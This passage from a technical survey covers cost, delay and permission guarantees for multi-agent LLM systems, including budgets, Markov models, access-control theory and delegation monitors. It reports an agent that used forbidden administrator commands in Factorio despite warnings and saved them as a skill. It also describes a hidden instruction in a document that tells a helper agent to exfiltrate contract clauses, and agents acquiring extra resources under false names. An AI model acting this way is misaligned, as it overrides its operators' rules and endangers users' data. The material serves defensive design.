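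By default, the library estimates input tokens from the number of bytes in the request, doubles the estimate for Anthropic's models, and reserves enough for the longest permitted answer. It typically sets aside 4 to 6 times the actual cost. Over 5,190 calls, the average was 6.2 times and the median 2.5. Without the doubling, the estimate for one request with complicated tool descriptions was too low by a factor of 1.88.

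The library returns the unused part of a reservation after the call, but an agent may still have to stop early. In a trial with a cap of 5 cents, the library allowed 22 of 40 tasks, which cost 4.04 cents in total, and refused the rest. The tasks had cost about 0.18 cents each, so the remaining 0.96 cents could have paid for several more. But reservations were on average 5.64 times the actual cost, or about 1.04 cents, slightly more than was left.

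Better estimates reduce the waste. A version that adjusts to earlier calls reserved a median of 2.1 times the cost. Asking the provider to count the tokens beforehand reduced this to between 1.0 and 1.1 times the cost, but added roughly 0.9 to 1.7 seconds to each call.

Returning unused money also makes the cap depend on the provider's usage reports. The author simulated a provider that reports only half of the true usage, and 666 of 1,000 sessions exceeded their cap, by 13.9% on average. When the provider reported only a fifth, every session exceeded its cap, by 138% on average. In a similar simulation, comparing the accounts with the actual bill after every three calls cut this average to 23%. A stricter program could treat each reservation as money spent and return nothing. The cap would no longer depend on the reports, but the agents would get much less done.

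Reasoning models, which generate hidden tokens before they answer, are the most serious gap. According to *Token Budgets*, providers bill for these tokens, the output limit does not cap them, and they can amount to 5 to 50 times the visible answer. Some limits may cover them, since the same paper describes OpenAI's `max_completion_tokens` as a hard cap that the provider's servers enforce. A developer should check which tokens a setting covers before relying on it, for example by sending a hard question with reasoning switched on and a low limit, then comparing the limit with the number of output tokens billed.

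If the provider offers a separate limit on reasoning tokens, the estimate should include that limit in full. At $15 per million tokens, a limit of 1,024 reasoning tokens adds about 1.5 cents to each call. For the invoice team's 50 calls, this would raise the proven limit from $2 to about $2.77.

### Agent Contracts

*Agent Contracts* (Ye and Tan, 2026) begins with a press report about two agents that spent eleven days asking each other for clarification and ran up a $47,000 bill. The paper proposes giving each agent a contract with seven parts: the input, the required output, the skills the agent may use, its resource limits, a time limit, success criteria, and stopping conditions.

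A contract starts as a draft, becomes active, and ends as fulfilled, violated, expired or terminated. Each change has a formal condition, but these conditions need some correction. An agent respects a limit if its consumption c is at most the budget b, yet the contract becomes "violated" as soon as c ≥ b, so an agent that uses exactly its budget both respects the limit and violates the contract. An agent may also meet its success criteria just after its time runs out, and no rule determines whether the contract is then fulfilled or expired.

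For teams, Ye and Tan add a conservation law. If a coordinator with budget B delegates work to n agents, their combined consumption must satisfy

c₁ + … + cₙ ≤ B

for every resource. The coordinator keeps 10 to 15% in reserve and divides the rest into budgets b₁ … bₙ, equally or according to the expected work. Since the budgets add up to at most B, the law holds if no agent exceeds its own budget. Agents that finish early return what they haven't used, and the coordinator can give it to others.

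The weak point is the condition that no agent exceeds its budget. Ye and Tan acknowledge that the provider reports a call's token use only after the call ends, so their monitor can block later calls but not the one that breaks the limit. In their test of the law with three agents on 50 research topics, one agent used 56,000 tokens against a budget of 40,000 before the monitor stopped it. They still report zero violations of the conservation law, apparently because they counted the budgets that the coordinator had handed out, which stayed within the total of 100,000 tokens.

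A program built on Agent Contracts can also refuse a call in advance if it has a price estimate. *Token Budgets* compared such a program with the Rust library and a Python counter under a 2-cent cap. All three allowed one call and refused the next.

Ye and Tan's most striking result comes from 70 programming problems, on which one agent wrote code and another reviewed it. With contracts, average use fell by 90%, from 34,606 tokens to 3,461. The 50,000-token limit probably contributed little to this reduction, since it was well above both averages. The contracts also cut the maximum rounds of revision from six to three, and the prompts showed the agents how much they had used. A few runaway attempts probably explain much of the reduction, because without contracts the standard deviation was about 73,000 tokens, roughly twice the average. The agents solved 37 problems with contracts and 42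 without. This difference is not statistically significant, but 70 problems are too few to rule out that the tighter limits prevented some correct solutions.

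## Predicting delay, load and expected cost

The invoice team can spend at most 2 dollars on a batch, but the company can't work out from this limit what a typical batch costs or how long it takes. If the coordination code cuts off every model call after a minute, 50 calls can't take more than 50 minutes, yet most batches may finish in five. Predicting typical behaviour requires probabilities, which someone has to measure or assume.

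### How long a step takes

*Multi-Objective Scheduling of LLM-Based Multi-Agent Workflows in Cloud Computing* (2026) describes an agent's running time by three quantities:

time = delay before the first token + output tokens ÷ tokens per second + time spent in tools.

Suppose a step waits 1 second for the first token, generates 400 tokens at 50 per second, and makes two half-second look-ups. It takes 1 + 8 + 1 = 10 seconds. For models that reason before they answer, *Toward Reliable Design of LLM-Enabled Agentic Workflows* (Yang and Zhu, 2026) adds a term for the reasoning tokens.

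The average time for a sequence of steps is the sum of their average times, but when agents work in parallel, the coordinator waits for the slowest. Suppose three readers work in parallel, and each independently takes 10 seconds with probability 0.8 and otherwise 20 seconds, because it needs a second attempt. Each reader takes 12 seconds on average, but the probability that all three finish within 10 seconds is only 0.8³ = 0.512, so the coordinator waits 14.9 seconds on average.

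The number of model calls, the running time and the cost can grow at different rates. *A Multi-Agent LLM Framework for Personalized Health Checkup Interpretation and Guidance* (2026) compared a team of agents with a single agent on the same questions. The team made 1.70 times as many model calls but took only 1.31 times as long (19.22 seconds against 14.72), because some of its agents ran at the same time. The cost per question roughly doubled, from $0.0095 to $0.0193.

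Typical costs also depend on discounts that a worst-case limit leaves out. *ACEM* (2026), a method for estimating the cost of software projects that use agents, cites savings of 41 to 80% from prompt caching, which lowers the price of processing the same text again.

### Retries as a Markov chain

A Markov chain is a transition system in which every step has a probability that depends only on the current state. Suppose one attempt to extract an invoice's details costs 4 cents and succeeds with probability 0.8, and the program tries again after every failure. The chain has two states, "working" and "done". Let E be the expected cost of getting from "working" to "done". The program pays for one attempt and, with probability 0.2, is back where it started:

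E = 4 + 0.2 × E, so E = 5 cents.

A task needs more than five attempts only if the first five all fail. The probability of this is 0.2⁵ = 0.00032, or 3.2 tasks in 10,000.

A larger chain has one such equation for each state. A probabilistic model checker such as PRISM derives the equations from a description of the system and solves them. Here is the retry loop in PRISM's language:

```
dtmc
module task
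  s : [0..1] init 0;    // 0 = working, 1 = done
  [attempt] s=0 -> 0.8:(s'=1) + 0.2:(s'=0);
  [] s=1 -> true;
endmodule

rewards "cents"
  [attempt] true : 4;
endrewards
```

PRISM calls a number attached to a state or step a "reward", but PRISM's *Costs and rewards* explains that it can equally be a cost. Two queries give the results above.

| Query | Meaning | Result |
|---|---|---|
| `R{"cents"}=? [ F s=1 ]` | Expected cost until the task is done | 5 |
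| `P=? [ F<=5 s=1 ]` | Chance of finishing within five attempts | 0.99968 |

If attempts differ in price, the description needs a variable for the money spent so far. The second query can then compute the probability that spending exceeds the limit.

### Failures that are not independent

The calculation assumes that a failed attempt doesn't make the next one more likely to fail. If 1% of invoices are unreadable and every attempt on them fails, the expected cost without a retry limit is infinite, because the agent keeps retrying each unreadable invoice forever at 4 cents per attempt.

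PRISM reports infinity here too. According to its *Reward-based properties*, the expected cost until "done" is infinite whenever the probability of reaching "done" is less than 1. A program that gives up after five attempts would therefore also get an infinite expected cost if the query measured cost only until "done". The query has to measure cost until the task is either done or abandoned.

With a limit of five attempts, no task costs more than 20 cents, and the average is 5.15 cents. The program abandons about 103 tasks in 10,000, of which 100 are unreadable.

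A developer measuring the success rate could easily miss this, because the first attempt succeeds on 79.2% of all invoices, which is close to 80%. If failures were independent, 0.208⁵ of the invoices, or 3.9 in 10,000, would fail five times. The true rate is 26 times higher. The developer can see the error only by recording success separately for each attempt.

| Attempt | Success rate if failures were independent | Actual success rate |
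|---|---|---|
| 1 | 79.2% | 79.2% |
| 2 | 79.2% | 76.2% |
| 3 | 79.2% | 63.9% |
| 4 | 79.2% | 35.4% |
| 5 | 79.2% | 10.9% |
| 6 | 79.2% | 2.5% |

Each attempt at a readable invoice still succeeds 80% of the time. The overall success rate falls because unreadable invoices make up a growing share of the remaining tasks. Giving the chain separate states for readable and unreadable invoices fixes this.

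Formulas for whole workflows often assume independence as well. Yang and Zhu multiply the success rates of agents that work in sequence. When two agents do the same task in parallel and one correct answer is enough, they calculate the chance of success as 1 − (1 − ρ₁)(1 − ρ₂), where ρ₁ and ρ₂ are the agents' success rates. By this formula, two agents that each read scanned documents with a success rate of 80% would together reach 96%. But if both use the same language model and fail on the same smudged scans, the rate stays at 80%. An outage at the provider can also make every agent that depends on it fail at once.

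Yang and Zhu also derive the best way to divide a fixed number of output tokens among agents in sequence. An agent that improves slowly with longer answers should get more tokens. In their example with five agents and 12,000 tokens, the slowest improver gets about 4,200 tokens and the fastest 1,260. Leaving aside errors in the hidden reasoning, all five then succeed 74% of the time, compared with 61% with an equal split. However, Yang and Zhu chose the agents' parameters and the shape of the improvement curve for the example, so a company would first have to measure both.

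### Combining free choice with chance

A Markov chain needs a probability for everything, including the language model's decisions. A Markov decision process (MDP) can leave those decisions as free choices, without probabilities, and still use measured probabilities for tool failures. *Efficient Algorithms for Time- and Cost-Bounded Probabilistic Model Checking* (2016) defines each step of an MDP as a free choice, after which chance determines the next state.

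The expected cost of an MDP depends on how its choices are made, so the checker calculates the lowest and highest expected cost over all possible ways of choosing. Suppose a reader can use either the usual language model for each attempt or a larger one that costs 9 cents and succeeds with probability 0.9. The expected cost is 5 cents if the reader always uses the usual model and 10 cents if it always uses the larger one. PRISM's `Rmin` and `Rmax` queries return these two values, and any mixture of choices has an expected cost within that range.

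If the reader can also pay 1 cent to reread the e-mail, which never completes the task, the highest expected cost becomes infinite because the agent might reread forever. In general, PRISM gives a finite maximum only if the task is certain to end whatever choices the agent makes. A limit on the number of steps, after which the program abandons the task, ensures that it ends.

Getting a single figure from an MDP requires fixing how its choices are made. *Verifying Memoryless Sequential Decision-making of Large Language Models* (2025) uses a language model to make them. This turns the MDP into a Markov chain, for which the model checker Storm can calculate exact probabilities. The method works for decisions that depend only on the current state, but most agents also see the history of the run.

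### Rates and load

Delay also depends on how many agents compete for the same service. PEPA (Performance Evaluation Process Algebra), developed by Jane Hillston, is a process calculus that can model this competition. Every action has a rate. The process (a, r).P performs action a after a random delay that averages 1/r and then continues as P. Components can also cooperate by performing certain actions only together, at the rate of the slower component.

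Suppose a provider accepts 50 calls a minute. An agent whose steps take 10 seconds makes 6 calls a minute. In PEPA, with N agents and rates per minute, this is

Agent = (call, 6).Agent

Provider = (call, 50).Provider

System = Agent[N] ⋈ Provider, cooperating on "call".

N agents make min(6N, 50) calls a minute. Eight agents make 48, which is within the limit of 50, but nine would make 54. If the agents wait their turn, nine agents share 50 calls a minute, so each step takes 10.8 seconds instead of 10. With 16 agents, each step takes 19.2 seconds, and the team gets no more done than with nine.

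If new calls keep arriving at the same rate, the queue grows by 4 calls a minute, and after 15 minutes a new call waits 72 seconds. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) recommends using one rate limiter for all agents that share a provider account and rejecting new tasks when the queue is full.

Even eight agents stay within the limit of 50 calls per minute only on average. If their calls come at random times, they exceed it in about one minute out of three. With seven agents, this happens in about one minute out of ten.

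### From a handful of components to hundreds

PEPA turns a description like this into a continuous-time Markov chain, and the number of states grows as it does in ordinary model checking. *Partial Evaluation of PEPA Models for Fluid-flow Analysis* (Clark, Duguid and colleagues, 2008) models a server that issues encryption keys to pairs of users. Each pair goes through six stages, from requesting a key to using it, so N pairs have 6ᴺ states, or 2,176,782,336 for 12 pairs. Counting only how many pairs are at each stage reduces this to 6,188, but solving the chain still became impractical beyond 32 pairs.

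For larger populations, *Fluid Flow Approximation of PEPA models* (Hillston, 2005) replaces the chain with differential equations. The number of pairs at a stage becomes a continuous quantity, which rises as pairs arrive from the previous stage and falls as they move on. Each stage has one equation, however many pairs there are. Clark and colleagues used this method for up to 500 pairs. Its results disagreed with those of the other methods for very small numbers of pairs and agreed better as the number grew.

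The equations describe averages, so they would miss the bursts in the load example. Simulation shows bursts. Its results approach the exact ones as the number of runs grows, but it can take a lot of computing for large systems (Pourranjbar, Hillston and Bortolussi, 2013, *Don't Just Go with the Flow*).

The key server also shows how small trials can miss load problems. With few users, the server was nearly always free when a request arrived, so how often users needed new keys made little difference. A pilot with three agents may miss load problems for the same reason. Zhao and Thomas's *A Cost Model Analysis of a Secure Key Distribution Centre* uses approximate bounds to estimate how many clients a given server can support in large systems.

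### What a security measure costs in time

*Performance Modelling of an Anonymous and Failure Resilient Fair-Exchange E-Commerce Protocol* (Almutairi and Thomas, 2019) uses PEPA to estimate the effect of a single security feature, customer anonymity. In the basic protocol, a customer buys a digital product from a merchant in five steps, and the payment reveals the customer's identity. The anonymous version uses digital coins and needs nine steps, four of them involving the bank.

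The merchant's average response times were "much larger" with anonymity, partly because the merchant has to check each coin with the bank before releasing the product. With 100 customers, raising the number of banks from 20 to 100 reduced the number of customers waiting for coins. The paper gives the response times only as graphs and sets every basic rate to 1. The results therefore show where queues form, but they can't be used to predict delays in seconds.

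Human approval is the security measure to examine in the invoice system. If the approver needs two minutes per invoice, a batch of 25 takes at least 50 minutes, however fast the agents are. Adding a second approver would shorten that time far more than using a faster language model.

### Learning the probabilities from recordings

For real agents, the probabilities have to come from observation. *ProbGuard* (Wang, Poskitt and colleagues, 2025) learns a Markov chain from recorded runs and uses it to intervene before an agent does something unsafe.

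1. An expert chooses yes-or-no facts that matter for safety, such as "the stove is on" and "the agent is in the kitchen". Each combination of answers is a state.
2. ProbGuard counts how often one state follows another. In one example, an agent in the kitchen with the stove off turned it on in 31 of 184 steps, or 16.85%. Where recordings are sparse, ProbGuard can add one to the count of each possible step, so that a step nobody has seen doesn't get probability zero.
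3. While the agent runs, PRISM calculates the chance that it will stay safe from its current state.
4. If this chance falls below a threshold, ProbGuard either stops the agent or adds a warning to its prompt.

Wang and colleagues tested it on simulated household tasks with an agent based on GPT-4o-mini.

| Intervention | Threshold | Unsafe | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 40.63% | 59.38% |
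| Stop | 0.3 | 29.17% | 48.96% |
| Stop | 0.5 | 21.35% | 41.14% |
| Stop | 0.7 | 5.20% | 20.31% |
| Stop | 0.9 | 2.60% | 10.42% |
| Warn | 0.9 | 14.07% | 47.74% |

Warnings gave the best compromise, cutting unsafe behaviour by 65% while the agent still completed 80% as many tasks as before. Stopping the agent at the strictest threshold prevented nearly all unsafe behaviour, but the agent then completed almost no tasks.

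The second test used Apollo, a driving system that combines neural networks with hand-written rules and contains no language model. In seven simulated scenarios, ProbGuard predicted every traffic violation or collision. With a threshold of 0.3, it raised no alarms in safe runs, and its warnings came between 0.01 and 15.84 seconds ahead. The shortest warning is useless because the check itself takes about 0.1 seconds. With a threshold of 0.7, warnings came up to 38.66 seconds ahead, but ProbGuard also raised an alarm in every safe scenario.

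The probabilities are rough because Wang and colleagues used only 30 recordings per task or scenario. To be 95% confident that an estimate is within 10 percentage points of the truth, they would have needed between 185 and 1,016 recordings for driving, and between 530 and about 100,000 for household tasks. They say they were testing whether the warnings are useful and did not try to certify the chains. Even enough recordings would not make the probabilities reliable if the chosen facts left out something that affects what the agent does next, as the retry chain leaves out whether an invoice is readable.

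*Measuring the Unmeasurable* (2026) proposes tests for this problem. Its program, TraceToChain, checks whether the recordings fit better with a chain in which the next state depends on the previous state as well as the current one, and whether the predicted times to success match the observed ones. On seven controlled sets of runs, the predicted success rates were within 5.3 percentage points of those in recordings kept back for testing. The program has not yet been tested on the raw recordings from SWE-bench and τ-bench, where the behaviour is likely to be messier.

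### When measured probabilities stop being true

Replacing the language model may invalidate a measured probability, though a proof under free choice still holds. If an update lowers the success rate of an extraction from 0.8 to 0.6, the expected cost without a retry limit rises by a third, from 5 to 6.67 cents. The share of tasks that need more than five attempts rises 32-fold, from 3.2 to 102 in 10,000. A prediction about rare events can therefore be badly wrong even when the average cost still looks plausible.

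A new prompt can have the same effect. ProbGuard, for example, learns the chain before deployment and doesn't update it during a run. Once it adds a warning to the prompt, the agent may behave differently from the agent in the recordings, so the calculated chance of staying safe may no longer apply.

A change in workload can change the expected cost even if the agents stay the same. Suppose extraction succeeds with probability 0.85 on typed invoices and 0.35 on scans. The average cost is 5.4 cents if 10% of invoices are scans, and it rises to 6.7 cents if a new supplier raises that share to 30%.

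One safeguard is to calculate with a range of success rates. *Probabilistic Model Checking Taken by Storm* (Volk, Heck and colleagues, 2026) describes how Storm handles interval MDPs, in which probabilities are known only to lie between two values. If the success rate is between 0.7 and 0.9, the expected cost is between 4.4 and 5.7 cents, and between 0.1 and 24 tasks in 10,000 need more than five attempts. The company then has to measure the rate again when the model, the prompt or the mix of invoices changes, and recalculate if the rate has left the range.

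A probability range measured on ordinary e-mail does not apply to an attacker, who can choose the text and try again. If a hidden instruction works on 1% of attempts and the attempts are independent, an attacker who sends 300 e-mails has a 95% chance of succeeding at least once. Anything an attacker can influence should therefore be a free choice in the system model, with no assigned probability, and only events such as a slow tool or a lost connection should have probabilities.

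## When agents start other agents and connections change

The proofs so far mostly describe a system whose parts stay the same for the whole run. Agents can change those parts in at least five ways, and each undermines a different piece of the description.

| Change | Example in the invoice system | What no longer holds |
|---|---|---|
| New agents | A reader starts three helpers for a long batch | The number of agents in the cost calculation |
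| Tools found at run time | A reader finds a currency converter on an MCP server | The list of actions on offer to the model |
| Permissions passed on | The coordinator gives a reader the bank token | The fixed permission rules that the solver checked |
| Resources acquired outside | An agent signs up for a scanning service and receives a key | The assumption that every permission comes from the company |
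| Plans written during the task | The coordinator invents a workflow for disputed invoices | The workflow graph |

The π-calculus can already describe the third change, because its processes can send each other channel names. The others need more work.

### A system without a workflow graph

*Prime Agent* (Karten, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes open-source coordination code in which several of these changes are routine. The model works by writing Python, and it starts a subagent by calling a function named `rlm`. The call returns immediately, so the parent can carry on while the subagent works. Each subagent has its own context, history and Python session. It can start its own subagents and message its parent, children and siblings.

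Karten and colleagues deliberately left out a fixed workflow graph so that the model decides how to divide the task. A tool such as Agentproof would therefore have no complete graph to extract. Access to files, the network and credentials follows the permissions of the environment where the software runs, so a child agent isn't automatically more restricted than its parent.

In a seven-day run of the factory-building game Factorio, Anthropic's Sonnet 5 started 633 subagents in 149 waves. At most seven worked at once, and none started subagents of their own. In a different Factorio run, an agent discovered that administrator commands could put materials straight into its machines. It used them despite regular reminders not to cheat, then saved the method as a skill, permanently adding an action that nobody had listed.

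### How fast the cost grows

Suppose the invoice company lets every agent start up to three others, and each agent still makes at most 10 calls at 4 cents. Starting from one agent, a tree with d levels below it contains at most

1 + 3 + 3² + … + 3ᵈ = (3ᵈ⁺¹ − 1) / 2

agents, each of which can spend 40 cents.

| Levels below the first agent | Agents | Highest total cost |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | $0.40 |
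| 1 | 4 | $1.60 |
| 2 | 13 | $5.20 |
| 3 | 40 | $16.00 |
| 4 | 121 | $48.40 |

Two levels are enough to exceed the 5 dollars. If all five members of the original team could start trees of this size, they could spend 26 dollars. Without a limit on the number of levels, the calculation gives no limit on cost.

A limit on levels alone is not enough. The Factorio tree had only one level, but its 634 agents, at 40 cents each, could have spent $253.60. Allowing only seven agents at a time would not have helped, since new ones kept replacing those that had finished. The limit of 10 calls per agent doesn't restrict the number of children, because a single call can produce a program that starts them in a loop.

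### Whether a permission can ever reach the wrong agent

Once agents can create other agents and pass permissions on, the company needs to know whether some chain of grants could give a reader the right to pay. Harrison, Ruzzo and Ullman (1976) studied this question for computer users and their programs in *Protection in Operating Systems*. They represented the permissions at any moment as a table with a row for each subject (here, an agent) and a column for each object (a file, an account or another agent). Each cell lists the subject's rights over the object.

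Commands change the table. A command may first test whether certain rights are present, and then carries out a sequence of operations. There are six operations: enter a right, delete a right, and create or destroy a subject or an object. Here are two commands for the invoice system:

```
command start_helper(parent, helper)
    create subject helper
    enter control into (parent, helper)
end

command share_pay(parent, helper, account)
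    if control in (parent, helper) and
       pay in (parent, account)
    then enter pay into (helper, account)
end
```

With these commands, any agent that holds `pay` can start a helper and give it the right to pay. This is easy to see in a system of two commands, but Harrison and colleagues proved that no algorithm can determine, for every set of commands and every starting table, whether a given right can leak to a new place.

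Like the proof about ATL, this proof builds a Turing machine, this time from the table. A Turing machine has a tape divided into squares, a head that is on one square at a time, and a finite list of instructions.

1. Each square of the tape becomes a subject.
2. The rights that a subject has over itself record the symbol on its square. If the head is there, they also record the machine's current state.
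3. A special right from each subject to the next keeps the squares in order.
4. Each instruction becomes a command. It tests for the right symbol and state, replaces them, and moves the state to a neighbouring subject.
5. When the head runs off the end of the tape, a command creates another subject.

The right that stands for "halted" appears in the table only if the machine stops. An algorithm for the leak question could therefore determine whether any given program stops, which is impossible.

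This construction needs an unlimited supply of new subjects. If the numbers of subjects and objects are fixed, there are finitely many possible tables, so a search can check every reachable one. For example, if a table records only which of 13 agents may pay from one account, there are 2¹³ = 8,192 possibilities. The construction also needs commands that test and change several cells together. Harrison and colleagues found an algorithm for "mono-operational" systems, where each command performs only one operation, but they called these systems "not terribly realistic". They are a poor fit for agents because a useful start command has to both create an agent and give it permissions.

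Tripunitara and Li, in *The Foundational work of Harrison-Ruzzo-Ullman Revisited*, found a mistake in the proof of how hard the mono-operational case is. The original proof ignored commands that delete rights, which can matter. A corrected proof still shows that finding a leak in such a system is NP-complete, so no known algorithm is fast in every case.

Tripunitara and Li also noticed that "leak" is ambiguous. Suppose that every evening the company removes the payment agent's right to pay, and every morning it restores it. By the 1976 definition, the morning grant is a leak, because the right enters a cell that did not contain it just before. Tripunitara and Li prefer to compare with the starting table, which would already contain the right in this example. Whether a right can leak is undecidable under their definition too.

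The theorem rules out a single algorithm that works for all systems, but some particular systems can still be proved safe. In an example by Tripunitara and Li, only a subject that can already read a file may give others the right to read it. Nobody has that right at the start, so nobody can ever get it. By the same argument, the bank account is safe if ordinary code holds the token, no agent holds `pay` at the start, and only a holder of `pay` can pass it on.

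Where no such argument is available, a developer can still search for a leak. *Towards a Uniform Framework for Dynamic Analysis of Access Control Models* (2017) describes heuristic algorithms that look for a sequence of inputs that puts the right in a new cell. Any such sequence is a counterexample, but a failed search leaves the question open.

### Systems of any size

A system that behaves correctly with two, three and four agents may still fail with more. Given a rule that produces one finite system for every size n, a model checker can examine each system separately. But Krzysztof Apt and Dexter Kozen proved in 1986 that no algorithm can determine, for every such rule, whether the systems of all sizes satisfy a given temporal property.

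The proof again uses Turing machines. Let the system of size n simulate a given machine for n steps and then wait, and let the property be "the machine never halts". If the machine halts after a million steps, systems of size 999,999 or less satisfy the property and all larger ones violate it. Checking every size up to 999,999 would therefore find no violation, even though the next size has one. The property holds for every size only if the machine runs forever.

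The rule in this theorem may be any program. A team of identical readers is much simpler, but that alone doesn't make the question decidable. Ichiro Suzuki showed in 1988 that it remains undecidable for identical processes arranged in a ring.

### Restrictions that make the questions decidable

Limiting how agents can pass permissions on makes the leak question much easier. Computer Security: Art and Science's *Foundational Results* contrasts the 1976 theorem with a system that Jones, Lipton and Snyder presented in the same year, in which an algorithm can answer the question in time proportional to the size of the system. This is the take-grant model. It draws permissions as arrows between agents and objects, and allows four kinds of change:

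- An agent with the right "take" over another can copy any right the other holds.
- An agent with the right "grant" over another can give it any right of its own.
- An agent can create a new agent or object and hold any rights over it.
- An agent can give up its own rights.

The rules have a surprising consequence. Suppose the coordinator holds `pay` and has the right "take" over a reader, while the reader has no rights over the coordinator. The arrow seems to let rights flow only towards the coordinator. But the two can get around this:

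1. The reader creates a helper, with "take" and "grant" over it.
2. The coordinator takes the "grant" right over the helper from the reader.
3. The coordinator grants `pay` to the helper.
4. The reader takes `pay` from the helper.

Under free choice, a proof has to assume that the coordinator may cooperate. So when every party is an agent that can act, two agents can share a right if any path of "take" and "grant" arrows connects them, regardless of which way the arrows point. A simple graph search can find such a path.

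Questions about any number of agents also become easier if the agents interact in limited ways. A cutoff is a number of agents such that a property that holds up to that number also holds for every larger number. For example, a coordinator might handle each reader's report separately, without waiting for the others or counting them. If a run with 40 readers contains a payment without approval, deleting every reader except the one that handled the invoice leaves a possible run that still contains the unapproved payment. So checking the system with one reader covers any number. The argument fails if the coordinator waits for three reports. It also fails for the budget, because deleting readers removes what they spent. Allen Emerson and Kedar Namjoshi proved in 1995 that, for rings of identical processes that pass a token, checking four processes is enough for many properties about pairs of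 processes.

In the π-calculus, the useful restriction is on the shape of the connections. Each state of a system can be drawn as a graph, with a point for every process and channel and a line wherever a process knows a channel. A system is depth-bounded if a single limit holds, in every state it can reach, on the length of paths that never visit a point twice. Roland Meyer proved in 2008 that an algorithm can decide whether such a system always terminates, and later work showed how to decide whether it can reach a state that contains a given bad pattern, such as a reader that holds `pay`.

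A coordinator with any number of readers, each on its own private channel, satisfies the condition because the longest path runs from one reader through the coordinator to another. A chain in which each agent starts the next and stays connected to it violates the condition unless the chain has a maximum length. Private channels between every pair of siblings also violate it, because a path can then pass through every sibling. Siblings can all share one common channel without violating the condition.

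Similar results exist for "open" multi-agent systems, in which agents come and go. In 2019, Kouvaros, Lomuscio and colleagues showed that checking these systems is undecidable in general, but found one class for which it is decidable. In 2011, Deniélou and Yoshida replaced the fixed list of participants in session types with roles that any number of participants can join or leave. The types can then define what a "reader" does without fixing the number of readers.

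### Two limits that hold in any tree

If the company controls each step that extends the tree of agents, a proof by induction covers every tree those steps can produce, so the company doesn't need to predict which one will form.

Let P(a) be the set of permissions that agent a holds. When a starts a child b, the coordination code requires P(b) ⊆ P(a), a rule called attenuation. The claim is that every agent's permissions always lie within P₀, the first agent's permissions when the task begins.

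- At the start, the first agent is the only one, and its permissions are P₀.
- Suppose the claim is true and agent a starts b. Then P(b) ⊆ P(a) ⊆ P₀, and nobody else's permissions change.
- Suppose a passes some of its permissions to an existing agent c. Everything c receives comes from P(a), so it lies within P₀ too.
- Removing permissions or stopping an agent can't break the claim.

Nothing in the proof depends on the number of agents, their connections or the model's choices.

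The existing budget proof still applies when an agent starts a child, because starting a child is another split. Under the splitting rule, the money spent plus all remaining balances never exceeds the original budget. Total spending therefore stays within 5 dollars in any tree of agents if the code charges the full price of every model call before making it.

The tree of 13 agents, which could have spent $5.20 before, now stays within $5. The first agent might keep 50 cents and give each of its three children $1.50. Each child keeps 30 cents and gives 40 cents to each of its own three. The total is 50 + 3 × 30 + 9 × 40 = 500 cents. Agents that start more helpers must fund them from their own share. At 4 cents a call, with no refunds, the whole batch can make at most 125 calls, however many agents share them. The agents could still start a million children with nothing to spend, so the company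 needs a separate limit on the number of agents to protect its servers.

### Attenuation in practice: DelegateGuard

In *DelegateGuard*, Tran-Truong, Vo and colleagues (2026) built a monitor that applies the attenuation rule to agents. Every grant records who holds it, its purpose, the kinds of data and operations it covers, where the holder may send data, and how many more levels of delegation it allows. A child's grant may not add anything to the parent's, and it must allow fewer further levels of delegation. When an agent's action moves data, the monitor checks that action against the agent's grant.

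In the main example, a user asks for a summary of a confidential contract, and the agent delegates the formatting to a helper. The helper may only transform the text and send it to the user. The contract contains a hidden instruction for the helper to send the restrictive covenants to an outside address first. The helper's grant doesn't include that address, so the monitor blocks the transfer.

Revoking a grant in DelegateGuard also revokes every grant derived from it, so a helper that resumes after the user has cancelled the task can do nothing. In the tests, DelegateGuard stopped all five such late actions, while a plain list of allowed destinations stopped none.

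The proof is again by induction. Only a trusted component can create a first grant, every later grant has passed the attenuation check, and no data moves without a check of the grant. So every transfer has an unbroken chain of active grants leading back to the user.

Tran-Truong and colleagues ran 45 attacks that required something outside the grant. Two small open models complied with 42 and 44 of them, and the monitor blocked every one, as they note any correct implementation would. Their more informative test widened the first grant. Adding one outside web address "for convenience" let 30 of the 45 attacks succeed, although the monitor worked correctly. Attenuation keeps every descendant within the first agent's permissions, so it gives little protection if those permissions are too broad.

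The same problem exists with ordinary access tokens. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa, 2026) describes a coding assistant that has to summarise the open issues in one GitHub repository. It needs two read-only tools, but a classic access token with the usual "repo" setting gives it about 40 tools, including 16 that can write, in every repository the user can reach.

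### Resources that come from outside

The proof of attenuation assumed that agents get permissions only from each other. Zhu and Wang (2026), in *Runtime Authorization for Resources Acquired by AI Agents*, examine what happens when they get them from somewhere else, such as a cloud provider. They give three examples:

- A task may spend 20 dollars on one isolated, read-only computer. The price, the order and the delivery are all correct, but the computer arrives with an administrator's credential and access to the outside network.
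- A task may have one active worker. The agent signs up under four names and gets four free ones.
- An agent buys a service, receives a credential and then gets a refund. The money comes back, but the credential still works.

The budget invariant holds in all three cases, and no agent has given another too much. The third case causes the most trouble for a budget that accepts refunds, because the agent could spend the same 20 dollars repeatedly and keep a working credential each time.

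Checking the purchase more carefully wouldn't help. Zhu and Wang prove that if two identical transaction records can deliver different resources, a monitor with access only to the records can't always make the right decision. If one resource is dangerous and the other harmless, the monitor has to either allow both or refuse both.

The proposed solution is to approve the delivered resource as well as the purchase. The resource first goes into quarantine, where the agent can't use it. A program then queries the provider to find out what the resource can actually do. The system activates it only if those abilities, together with everything the task already holds, fit within limits set in advance. The agent never sees the raw credential and has to use the resource through an intermediary. If a provider doesn't support this arrangement, agents aren't allowed to use its resources.

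This adds a new kind of step to the induction, "activate a resource", and a condition that makes it safe. The upper limit is now whatever the company decided a task may ever acquire, rather than what the first agent held. In tests, the design accepted all 20 harmless sequences of events and rejected all 40 dangerous ones. Zhu and Wang had registered those sequences themselves, so the result mainly confirms that the design follows its own rules. They don't claim to decide every question about who can acquire what, and they cite the 1976 theorem as the reason. Their guarantees cover only resource types that somebody has described beforehand.

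### Permissions that are harmless apart

Attenuation also doesn't stop agents from combining their permissions. Suppose the coordinator may read the supplier register and send e-mail. It gives the first permission to one helper and the second to another. Each helper has fewer permissions than the coordinator, but if they can communicate, the first can read the register and pass its contents to the second, which can e-mail them to an outsider.

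Zhu and Wang therefore express each limit as a condition on all the resources a task holds at once. A limit might allow a task to read sensitive data or to publish, but not both. The condition must be "downward closed", which means that if it allows a set of resources, it also allows any subset of them, so a task can never violate a limit by giving up a resource.

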